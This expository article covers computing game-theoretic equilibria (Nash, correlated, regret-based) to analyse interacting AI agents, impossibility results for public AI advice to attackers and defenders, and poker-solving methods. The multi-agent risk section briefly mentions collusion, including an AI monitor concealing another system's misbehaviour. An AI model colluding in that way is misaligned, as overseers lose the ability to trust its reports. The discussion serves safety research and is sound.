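# Computing equilibria to analyse interacting AI agents: what is tractable, what is not, and what approximation does to safety conclusions

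## Games, equilibria and what it means to compute one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff for every player at every outcome. The theory's standard prediction is an equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player can gain by changing only its own actions. Mathematicians and economists developed these ideas for people, firms and states. AI safety researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence on behalf of an owner and increasingly deal with one another.

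*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers one case for using equilibria. The institute combines three methods to make its best guesses about powerful AI systems: extrapolating from existing models, calculating optimal strategies for agents with unlimited computing power (the usual reading of a Nash equilibrium), and calculating them for agents with limited computing power. Extrapolation becomes less reliable the more the next model differs from the last, whereas an equilibrium depends on incentives, which may stay the same while the models change. But an analyst must first find the equilibrium, and for many games nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that only about ten full-time researchers work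 on game theory for interacting AIs.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for models without this training. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for one agent without making the others worse off. They cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the burden of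 pollution, and even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level, or when an AI monitor conceals misbehaviour by the system it should be watching.

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to fix much miscoordination. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable. Making each agent faithful to its owner is not enough, because the owners' interests also diverge.

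The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* distinguishes fully cooperative games, in which agents share all their objectives, from fully competitive games, in which their objectives are opposed, and mixed-motive games, which have some of each. Game theorists call a two-player game of pure opposition zero-sum, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. General-sum games don't have this restriction, and most of the computational difficulty arises in them.

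### Chicken and its Nash equilibria

In a normal-form game, each player chooses one action at the same time as the others, and a table gives the payoffs for each combination of actions. In Chicken, a small example, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can dare (keep going) or yield (swerve). The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff, and the second is the column driver's.

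| | Column dares | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Two bargaining agents that can each hold out or concede face a payoff table much like the one in the car example if a breakdown is the worst result for both.

A player can choose a single action, called a pure strategy, or use a mixed strategy, which means assigning a probability to each action and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a list of independently chosen strategies, one per player, from which no player can raise its expected payoff by deviating alone.

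The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other yields. If Row dares and Column yields, Row earns 7 and would earn 6 by yielding, while Column earns 2 and would earn 0 by daring, so neither gains by switching alone. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both daring is not an equilibrium, because either driver could yield and earn 2 instead of 0. Both yielding gives the largest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could dare and earn 7 instead of 6.

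There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A driver has reason to randomise only if daring and yielding pay the same; otherwise it would always take the better one. Suppose Column dares with probability p. Then Row expects

- 0·p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 7p from daring, and
- 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p from yielding.

The two are equal when p = 1/3, and the same calculation with the roles reversed gives Row's probability. So each driver dares with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3 (about 4.67), and they crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. There is no fourth equilibrium. If one driver plays a pure strategy, the other has a single best reply, so the only possible equilibria are the pure ones. If both randomise, both must be indifferent, which requires p = 1/3.

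John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium of this kind. His theorem does not provide a way to choose among equilibria when there are several. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it likes best, both dare and they crash, although each has followed an equilibrium strategy. The two driving models that pulled to opposite sides of the road had the same problem, even though their interests did not differ.

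### Advice from a mediator

Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Robert Aumann dropped that requirement in the 1970s. His correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions, which one can picture as a trusted mediator who draws an outcome and privately tells each player its own part. All players know the distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if each player, having heard its recommendation, does best to follow it so long as the others follow theirs. Write s for the outcome drawn, sᵢ for player i's part, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The condition is

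E[uᵢ(s) | sᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) | sᵢ]

for every player i, every recommendation sᵢ and every alternative action sᵢ′.

In Chicken, suppose the mediator draws one of three cards with equal probability: both yield, only Row dares, or only Column dares. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", and gets 7 by obeying rather than 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either word, and expects (2 + 6)/2 = 4 from yielding and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 from daring. Both drivers therefore obey, expect 5 each, and never crash. If the mediator instead draws "both yield" with probability 1/2 and each of the other cards with probability 1/4, each driver's expected payoff rises to 5.25, and a driver who hears "yield" is indifferent between yielding and daring. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden,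 2018) gives the traffic light as a more familiar example of a mediator.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker still. Each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its recommendation, so the inequality is the same but without conditioning on sᵢ. When each player has only two actions, coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria are the same. Committing to dare in advance differs from obeying only when the recommendation would have been "yield", so it is the same deviation as disobeying "yield".

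With three actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose each driver can also brake hard, which affects the other driver exactly as yielding does but lowers the braking driver's own payoff by one point. Let the mediator draw with equal probability "both brake" (5, 5), "Row dares, Column yields" (7, 2) and "Row yields, Column dares" (2, 7). A driver who always obeys expects (5 + 7 + 2)/3 = 14/3. A driver who opts out expects the same from always daring, (7 + 7 + 0)/3, or always yielding, (6 + 6 + 2)/3, and less from always braking. Nobody gains by opting out in advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to brake knows that the other was told the same, and would get 7 instead of 5 by daring.

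The three sets are therefore nested. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because when players randomise independently, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from its own recommendation, and every action it uses is a best reply. Every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because advice that is best to follow after each recommendation is also best to follow on average. The cards and the braking example show that the converse of each statement is false.

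Computing an equilibrium gets easier as the set of equilibria grows, at least for games in table form. The conditions for correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the outcomes, so linear programming (optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints) can solve them. The Nash conditions lose this advantage because they multiply one player's probabilities by another's, which makes them nonlinear. As Roughgarden points out, the larger set also gives a weaker prediction, because it rules out fewer outcomes.

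### Games with several moves

An extensive-form game represents an interaction that unfolds over time as a tree of moves, with payoffs at the ends of the branches. Players may not see everything that has happened, so positions that the player to move cannot tell apart are grouped into an information set. A pure strategy in such a game specifies one action for each of the player's information sets.

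Chicken can also be drawn as a tree in which Row moves first and Column second. If Column cannot see Row's move, its two positions form one information set and the game is the table above. If Column can see it, Column has two information sets and four plans: always dare, always yield, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row. The sensible forecast then seems to be that Row dares and Column yields. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Column plans to always dare and Row, expecting that, yields. Row would not gain by deviating, because daring would give it 0 instead of 2.

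Game theorists usually discard such an equilibrium, since Column would not carry out the threat once Row had dared. They keep only the subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the players' plans form an equilibrium in every part of the tree that can stand as a game of its own. AISI warns that this filter may be too strict for AI agents, which might be able to show each other their code and so make a threat believable. It lists the right choice of solution concept for AIs as an open problem, so an algorithm can correctly compute an equilibrium that is the wrong kind for analysing them.

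### Near-equilibria and regret

Algorithms often find only an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. This definition does not directly limit how much the players' behaviour, or the chance of an accident, can differ from that in an exact equilibrium.

In Chicken, an approximate equilibrium can lead to more crashes than the exact equilibria do. If both drivers toss a fair coin, each expects 3.75, and the best deviation, always yielding, would raise that to 4. The gain of 0.25 on a scale of 7 is about 0.036, so the coin tosses form a 0.036-equilibrium. Although this approximation error is small, the drivers crash one time in four, compared with one in nine in the exact mixed equilibrium and never in the pure ones.

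Regret is the corresponding measure for agents that learn by playing repeatedly. It is how much more the player would have earned per round, on average, by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If a driver yields ten times in a row against an opponent who yields eight times and dares twice, the driver earns 8 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52. Daring every time would have earned 56, so the regret is 0.4 per round. Swap regret is a stricter measure in which the alternative may depend on the action played, such as daring in every round where the player yielded and leaving the other rounds unchanged.

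If every player's regret is at most ε, the record of their joint play, treated as a probability distribution, is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player's swap regret is low, it is an approximate correlated equilibrium. Neither result requires a mediator, because the players' shared history correlates their actions. Low regret is easy to achieve. In the method that Roughgarden calls smooth fictitious play, each player favours actions that would have done well so far, with weights that grow exponentially in past payoff. With m actions per player, a number of rounds proportional to (log m)/ε² is enough to bring regret down to ε.

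### How large the game is, and how hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Complexity theorists call problems that have such algorithms tractable and write P for the class of them. Whether an algorithm is polynomial depends on what counts as the input. A payoff table for k players with m actions each has m^k cells, so with ten actions each, two players need 100 cells and ten players need ten billion. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the table is no use when the table is too large to write down.

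Trees describe long games compactly, but a player with 40 information sets and two actions at each has 2⁴⁰ pure strategies, about a trillion, so converting the tree to a table is impractical. The textbook claim that correlated equilibria are easy to compute therefore needs qualifying. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, confirm that it holds for tables and prove that in a broad class of games with much larger strategy sets, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium.

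Three more classes help define "hard". NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take values that make it true. Such values are the proof of a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether P equals NP was still unsolved at the end of November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026).

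The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, as NP does for "yes" answers. Many safety claims are of this kind. For example, a single equilibrium that leads to a crash refutes the claim "No equilibrium of this game leads to a crash", but confirming the claim requires ruling out a crash in every equilibrium.

Finding a Nash equilibrium fits awkwardly into NP because an equilibrium always exists. Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved that for two-player games the search cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, and Roughgarden explains the argument. If the search were NP-hard, we could convert any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists. An equilibrium of an unsatisfiable formula's game would then be a short, checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Few complexity theorists believe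 that such proofs exist for all unsatisfiable formulas.

Papadimitriou defined PPAD as the class of search problems that always have a solution because a path with a known start in a huge directed graph must end somewhere. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. It is not known whether such problems can be solved in polynomial time.

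All these labels describe worst cases. A PPAD-completeness result rules out, on the usual assumptions, an algorithm that is fast on every game, but the particular game an analyst is studying may still be easy to solve. For example, Chicken takes a few lines of arithmetic, and linear programming can solve every two-player zero-sum game.

The labels also describe growth in the limit, so even a landmark theoretical result can leave practical computation unchanged. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Many finer hardness results had relied on it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, explains that those results have lost their premise but are not thereby false, and that the new algorithm offers nothing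 new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it changes nothing for any formula that fits in a computer.

### Four questions about the same game

"We computed the equilibrium" can be an answer to quite different questions, and a safety analyst should know which one is at issue.

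A player's guarantee is the largest expected payoff it can secure whatever its opponent does. In Chicken, a driver who dares with probability q expects only 2(1 − q) if the other dares, so the best guarantee is 2, from always yielding. In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantee equals the player's equilibrium payoff. To compute it, let Aᵢⱼ be Row's payoff when Row plays i and Column plays j. Row looks for probabilities xᵢ and the largest number v such that Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ v for every column j, which is a linear program. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that Column can hold Row down to this v, so neither side loses by committing to its strategy first. Row's equilibrium strategy therefore secures at least v even against an opponent that is foolish, malicious or far more capable, provided the game is modelled correctly. General-sum equilibria offer no such protection. In Chicken, a driver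 who plays the mixed equilibrium strategy expects 4.67 if the other driver does too, but only 1.33 if the other dares.

Sometimes the analyst wants just one equilibrium, as an example of stable behaviour. One is enough to show that an outcome is possible. For example, the mixed equilibrium of Chicken proves that crashes can happen even when both players are rational. But if the game has other equilibria, finding one is poor evidence about what will happen. Hammond and colleagues note that even the idea that there is one "right" equilibrium for theorists to identify is contentious.

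A claim of safety usually has to cover every equilibrium. A solver that stopped at the first pure equilibrium of Chicken would find no crashes and miss the mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers crash one time in nine. The conclusion also depends on the equilibrium concept. If the drivers can condition on a shared signal, a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium in which they crash one time in five. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a bad outcome that no coarse correlated equilibrium allows is ruled out for all three. An outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows may still occur in a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

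Agents may not reach an equilibrium at all. Roughgarden gives some weight to the argument that agents will not quickly find an equilibrium that no fast algorithm can find. He finds it less convincing that agents will quickly find whatever a fast algorithm can, because a fast linear program does not resemble the way players make decisions. In two-player zero-sum games, the average behaviour of smooth fictitious players approaches a Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. No comparable result is possible for general two-player games if each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that the communication needed to reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium then grows as a power of the number of actions, and this limit applies to every learning process of this type. Low-regret learners do quickly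 reach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so that is the set to examine for such agents.

Even zero-sum games lose their usual guarantees when a player's payoff isn't concave in its own strategy, as can happen when players tune continuous parameters. Theorists then often settle for local equilibria, where no player can make a first-order gain through a small change to its own strategy. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) constructs a simple quadratic zero-sum game whose local equilibria form a six-edged loop and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule that stays at rest at all these equilibria can make the whole set stable and also converge to it from every starting point. The obstacle is the shape of the set, so more computing power would not remove it. Particular learners may still converge from particular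 starting points, but the analyst has to establish this for the agents in question.

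## Public advice from an AI to an attacker and a defender

Someone who wants to upset a coworker can ask a chatbot how to do it, or can pretend to be the target and ask which tactics to expect. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) tried both requests on Claude Opus 5.5 in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. The model refused the first and answered the second with a list of tactics and examples of how each might sound, which an attacker could use as readily as a victim. A cleverer AI might find advice that would help a defender without helping an attacker. To find out whether such advice always exists, they use a zero-sum game, where it is clear what helping one side means.

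In the model, a defender picks a row of a payoff table and an attacker picks a column at the same time. Both know the table, and the attacker wants only to make the defender's payoff small. An AI with unlimited computing power publishes advice that both can read.

### The two linear programs

Suppose the defender's payoffs are as follows.

| | Attacker plays Left | Attacker plays Right |
|---|---|---|
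| **Defender plays Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defender plays Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

The defender looks for probabilities p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1 and secure the largest possible v:

- 3p₁ + p₂ ≥ v, in case the attacker plays Left, and
- 2p₂ ≥ v, in case he plays Right.

Substituting p₂ = 1 − p₁ turns the left-hand sides into 1 + 2p₁ and 2 − 2p₁. The first rises with p₁ and the second falls, so their minimum is largest where they are equal, at p₁ = 1/4. Her maximin strategy is therefore (1/4, 3/4), which guarantees her 3/2.

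The attacker solves the corresponding problem, choosing probabilities q₁ and q₂ to minimise w subject to 3q₁ ≤ w and q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ w. His minimax strategy is (1/2, 1/2), which limits the defender's expected payoff to 3/2.

The two numbers agree, as the minimax theorem guarantees for every zero-sum table. In symbols, the theorem is

max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq,

where A is the table and p and q are the two mixed strategies. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, derives it from a general fact about linear programs. Each player's program is the "dual" of the other's. What the defender can secure never exceeds what the attacker can hold her to, and the duality theorem guarantees that the best values on the two sides coincide. A pair of optimal strategies is therefore easy to check: if one secures 3/2 and the other concedes at most 3/2, neither player can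 improve on them.

Solving a linear program takes polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in the algorithms known until recently, the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the payoffs. OpenAI removed that dependence in November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. But nobody knows how to speed up linear programming dramatically by dividing the work among many processors, and the impossibility result depends on this.

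### Getting the attack from the defence

Suppose the AI publishes only the defender's strategy, (1/4, 3/4). The attacker can see that she uses both rows, and a little arithmetic shows him that both of his columns concede 3/2. His own optimal strategy must make the rows she uses pay her equally. That gives him three equations:

- 3q₁ = v
- q₁ + 2q₂ = v
- q₁ + q₂ = 1

The only solution is q₁ = q₂ = 1/2 with v = 3/2, so he has found his minimax strategy without solving a linear program. If he had a third column that always gave the defender 2, he would leave it out of the equations because it gives her more than 3/2 against her strategy.

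In a large table, the hard part is finding which rows and columns the optimal strategies use. A 20-by-20 table has about 138 billion ways to choose an equal number of rows and columns. Linear programming finds the right choice without trying them all, but an attacker who has the defender's strategy can read the choice directly from it.

Mattsson and colleagues make this precise with the class DET, which contains the problems that reduce to computing the determinant of an integer matrix. Solving a system of linear equations that has exactly one solution is in DET. Every problem in DET is also in NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in parallel in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Linear programming, by contrast, is P-hard, so a fast parallel algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists doubt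 that every problem in P has such an algorithm.

The set of problems known to be in NC is still growing. In June 2026 five researchers proved that bipartite matching (pairing off two groups, given who accepts whom) is in NC, settling a question from the 1980s, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*. But matching, unlike linear programming, was not known to be P-hard. A proof that linear programming is in NC would show that all of P is in NC.

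Lemma 1 of the paper concerns generic zero-sum tables, in which no mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k pure best replies. It has two parts:

- Computing a minimax strategy is P-hard.
- Computing a minimax strategy when a maximin strategy is already known is in DET.

Being generic is a mild condition, because adding a little random noise to the payoffs of any table makes it generic with probability 1. If a table isn't generic, the equations may not be enough. Suppose Top gives the defender 1 against either column, while Bottom gives her 3 against Left and 0 against Right. She should always play Top, and both columns are then best replies. The equations now put no limit on how often the attacker plays Left, but if he plays it more than a third of the time, she does better with Bottom. So he must also satisfy an inequality, and solving a large system of inequalities is linear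 programming again.

To prove hardness, Mattsson and colleagues adapt a construction by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, which turns a circuit of AND and OR gates into a game. Each wire has two columns, one for carrying a 1 and one for carrying a 0. The rows penalise the column player for any mixture of columns that misdescribes the circuit. In an OR gate's row, for instance, the column player loses a point for a 1 on the output wire and gains a point for a 1 on either input. Another row penalises a 0 at the circuit's final output. The column player can then avoid an expected loss exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Evaluating a circuit is the standard example of a problem that seems to require working in sequence, since each gate has to wait for the gates before it.

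### Three requirements that conflict

Theorem 2 assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and every problem in DET, but nothing harder. It proves that no AI can meet all of these requirements:

- Maximal helpfulness: for every generic table, the AI gives the defender enough information to compute her maximin strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: for at least one generic table, the attacker gets too little information to compute his minimax strategy.
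- No situational awareness: the AI gives the same advice to everyone, along with everything needed to interpret it.

If the defender can compute her maximin strategy from the advice, so can the attacker, because he reads the same advice and is at least as capable. By Lemma 1, he then only needs to solve linear equations. This proof holds for every generic table.

Any two of the requirements are compatible, provided the attacker cannot solve every table unaided. The AI can meet two of them by telling only the defender, publishing the strategy to everyone, or staying silent. If DET equalled P, the attacker would need no advice, and the theorem would still hold but would have nothing to do with the AI.

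"Harmfulness" in this theorem refers to what the attacker can compute, not what the defender loses. A defender who plays (1/4, 3/4) in the example expects 3/2 against either column, whether or not the attacker has solved his equations. But the advice can hurt a defender who ignores it. If she always plays Top and he always plays Left, she earns 3, but once he has read the advice and mixes evenly, she earns 3/2 on average.

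### A game built on the Partition problem

Mattsson and colleagues also give a version for an attacker who can carry out any polynomial-time computation. This attacker may seem less artificial than one who can solve linear equations but not linear programs, since a modern computer solves most payoff tables easily. In this version, the defender has n resources of different strengths and assigns each to target L or target R. The attacker strikes one target with exactly half the defender's total strength. The stronger side at that target gets 1 and the other gets −1. A coin toss settles a tie at L, and the defender wins a tie at R. The defender's expected payoffs depend only on how much strength she places at L.

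| Strength placed at L | Attack on L | Attack on R |
|---|---|---|
| **More than half** | 1 | −1 |
| **Exactly half** | 0 | 1 |
| **Less than half** | −1 | 1 |

Strengths of 3, 2, 2 and 1 can be split evenly into 3 + 1 and 2 + 2, but strengths of 3, 3 and 2 cannot. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split evenly is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard. If no even split exists, the attacker should strike each target half the time, and the game's value is 0. If one exists, he should strike L two-thirds of the time, and the value is 1/3. The defender's maximin strategy then uses even splits with probability 2/3. If the attacker sees her strategy as a short list of deployments, he only has to check whether any of them is an even split. The three requirements conflict again, but the AI's advice causes the conflict only if P differs from NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judges that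 none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 brings us closer to knowing whether it does.

The theorem's idea of harm may have little to do with the defender's interests. Without advice, she can put everything at L or everything at R with equal probability, which earns her exactly 0 against either attack. If an even split exists and the AI publishes her maximin strategy, she secures 1/3. The advice improves the attacker's guarantee by at most 1/9, because he could already come within 1/9 of his optimum by striking L with probability 5/9, whether or not an even split exists. On these numbers the defender should want the AI to publish, although the theorem counts the advice as maximally harmful.

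Partition is hard only when the strengths are numbers with many digits. For 100 resources with whole-number strengths up to 1,000, a textbook method that records which totals are reachable solves it in about five million steps.

### When the AI knows something the players do not

The paper's other model limits information instead of computation. The AI knows the state of the world, while the players know only the probability of each state and trust what the AI discloses. Mattsson and colleagues measure the defender's payoff directly in this model.

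In the treasure game, a treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and an attacker and a defender each search one of them. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and in every other case each player gets 1/2. Without advice, each expects 1/2. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, she always finds it and shares it half the time, so she expects 3/4. If the AI announces the place publicly, both go there and each gets 1/2, so the defender does no better than she would without advice.

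Partial disclosure can avoid the conflict. In another of their games there are four equally likely states. In states A and B the defender can earn 1 by choosing the right row, whatever the attacker does. In C and D the attacker can hold her to 0 by choosing the right column, and her own choice has no effect. Full disclosure earns her 1/2 on average, the same as silence. If the AI announces the state when it is A or B but sends the same message for C and D, she earns 1 in the first two states and 1/2 on average in the others, which is an average of 3/4 overall. Telling her everything in private would not earn her any more. This works because the facts useful to her are separate from those useful to him, unlike in the treasure game. Finding the best disclosure policy can be intractable. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof by Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi that the problem is NP-hard even in a restricted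 class of security games.

### Conflicts that are not zero-sum

Few real attackers want only to hurt their victims. A thief wants the money and may not care about the owner's distress. Mattsson and colleagues do not suggest that most conflicts are zero-sum. They chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harmfulness are easy to define in them.

Lemma 1 does not carry over to general-sum games. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that a player can compute a maximin strategy from its own payoffs alone. The defender's strategy therefore need not reveal anything about the strategy that best protects an attacker with different aims. The attacker can still work out his best reply if he expects the defender to follow the advice, but he cannot push her below the payoff that her maximin strategy guarantees.

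Other dangers appear instead. In one of the paper's general-sum games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publicly prove which she is. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

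Without the AI, the attacker's expected payoff is 1/2 from a major attack, 3/2 from a minor one and 1 from none. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. An AI that acts in the defender's interest will reveal her strength when she is strong, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. But he then takes silence as a sign that she is weak and launches a major attack, and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, she would still get 2.

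Private advice can also leave the defender worse off, even when the AI shares her goal and makes no mistakes. In a related game, the AI privately gives her information that improves her options, but the attacker anticipates this and changes his action, and her payoff falls from 3 to 2.

### Repeated use and approximate advice

The model allows a single exchange with an anonymous user, whereas real providers can learn something about the user. Mattsson and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict early access to some frontier models to approved parties. An AI could also ask a user who claims to be the victim what has happened so far and how it felt, or encrypt its answer so that only a known defender can read it. All of these measures relax the requirement that the AI have no situational awareness. An attacker can invent experiences or behave well for several rounds, so the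 benefit depends on what the AI can verify and how much the attacker gives up by pretending.

A more serious limit of the computational theorem is that it applies only to exact optima. Fortnow and colleagues point out that players can find nearly optimal strategies efficiently in parallel. One way is for one player to use a form of smooth fictitious play while the other always plays its best reply. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, both players' average strategies are within ε of optimal after 9 ln n/ε² rounds. For 1,000 actions and an error of 0.01, that is about 620,000 rounds, and many processors can share the work of each round. Khachiyan and Grigoriadis, in *A sublinear-time randomized approximation algorithm for matrix games*, give a parallel method whose expected running time, for a fixed error, grows only with the square of the logarithm of the table's size.

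The theorem requires methods in DET, which these may not be, but an attacker who can solve large systems of equations could probably run them. He and the defender could then each get within one per cent of their optimum without the AI, so for games small enough to write as a table, the help and harm in Theorem 2 concern only that last one per cent. This also weakens the case for deliberately approximate advice, one of the compromises in the paper. The attacker could do about as well alone, and Mattsson and colleagues expect competition between AI companies to discourage answers that are less useful than they could be.

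In the Partition game, by contrast, the defender has 2ⁿ possible deployments, and an attacker who does not know whether an even split exists cannot guarantee an error below 1/9. Even approximation can be hard in games too large to write as a table. Fortnow and colleagues prove that estimating the value of a zero-sum game described by a circuit is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

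## Poker and Go programs: worst-case loss in large two-player games

Poker, Go and Stratego have far too many pure strategies to list in a payoff table. With two players these games are zero-sum, so each side has a strategy that secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does. The natural measure of a strategy is its exploitability, which is how much it loses, relative to that value, against its worst-case opponent. A program can do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable, as several famous programs have turned out to be.

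Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. Player 1 bets another chip or passes. After a bet, player 2 calls or folds. After a pass, player 2 passes or bets. If he bets, player 1 calls or folds. The higher card wins one chip if both players passed and two chips after a call. A player who folds loses one chip.

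### Sequences instead of plans

In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets, two for each card, with two actions at each. That gives each player 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, few enough to list in a table. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*).

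Romanovskii in 1962, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel in the 1990s, avoided this explosion by attaching probabilities to sequences of a player's own moves instead of to complete plans. Suppose player 1 holds the queen. Her sequences are "bet", "pass", "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold". If she passes with probability 0.6 and then calls a bet half the time, "pass, then call" has weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The weights have to satisfy two linear equations:

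- x(bet) + x(pass) = 1
- x(pass, call) + x(pass, fold) = x(pass)

Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives how often she calls, so the weights fully describe her strategy. This works if players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them.

With four sequences for each card and an empty sequence to start from, each player has 13 weights instead of 64 probabilities. An expected payoff in terms of the original move probabilities would multiply player 1's chance of passing by her chance of calling. In terms of weights, it is linear in each player's strategy. Let A hold the payoff at each end of the tree times the probability of the deal, and let Ex = e and Fy = f be the equations for the two players' weights x and y. Player 1 has to solve

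max_x min_y xᵀAy, subject to Ex = e, Fy = f and x, y ≥ 0.

For any fixed x, player 2's best reply solves a linear program. von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, starts from linear-programming duality, which allows us to replace that inner problem with its dual and obtain a single linear program:

maximise fᵀv over x and v, subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

Its size is proportional to the size of the tree. In Kuhn poker, A has 13 rows and 13 columns but only 30 nonzero entries, one for each of the five ways each of the six deals can end.

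Bowling and colleagues describe this as the first method to solve games with hidden information in time polynomial in the size of the tree. In 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm used it on Rhode Island hold'em, which has 3.94 million information sets after they removed its symmetries. Memory then became the obstacle, because efficient linear-programming methods use memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets.

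### Counterfactual regret minimisation by hand

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, replaced the linear program with a learning process whose memory grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. Two copies of the algorithm play each other repeatedly. At every information set I, each copy keeps a running total for each action a:

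R(I, a) = Σₜ wₜ(I) · [uₜ(I, a) − uₜ(I)]

Here uₜ(I) is the player's expected payoff from I onwards under the strategies of round t, and uₜ(I, a) is the same payoff if it takes action a at I. The weight wₜ(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead to I if the player always chose the actions that lead there, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, it chooses all actions with equal probability.

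The chance that player 1 is dealt the jack never changes, so it cancels out of the comparison for her opening move with that card.

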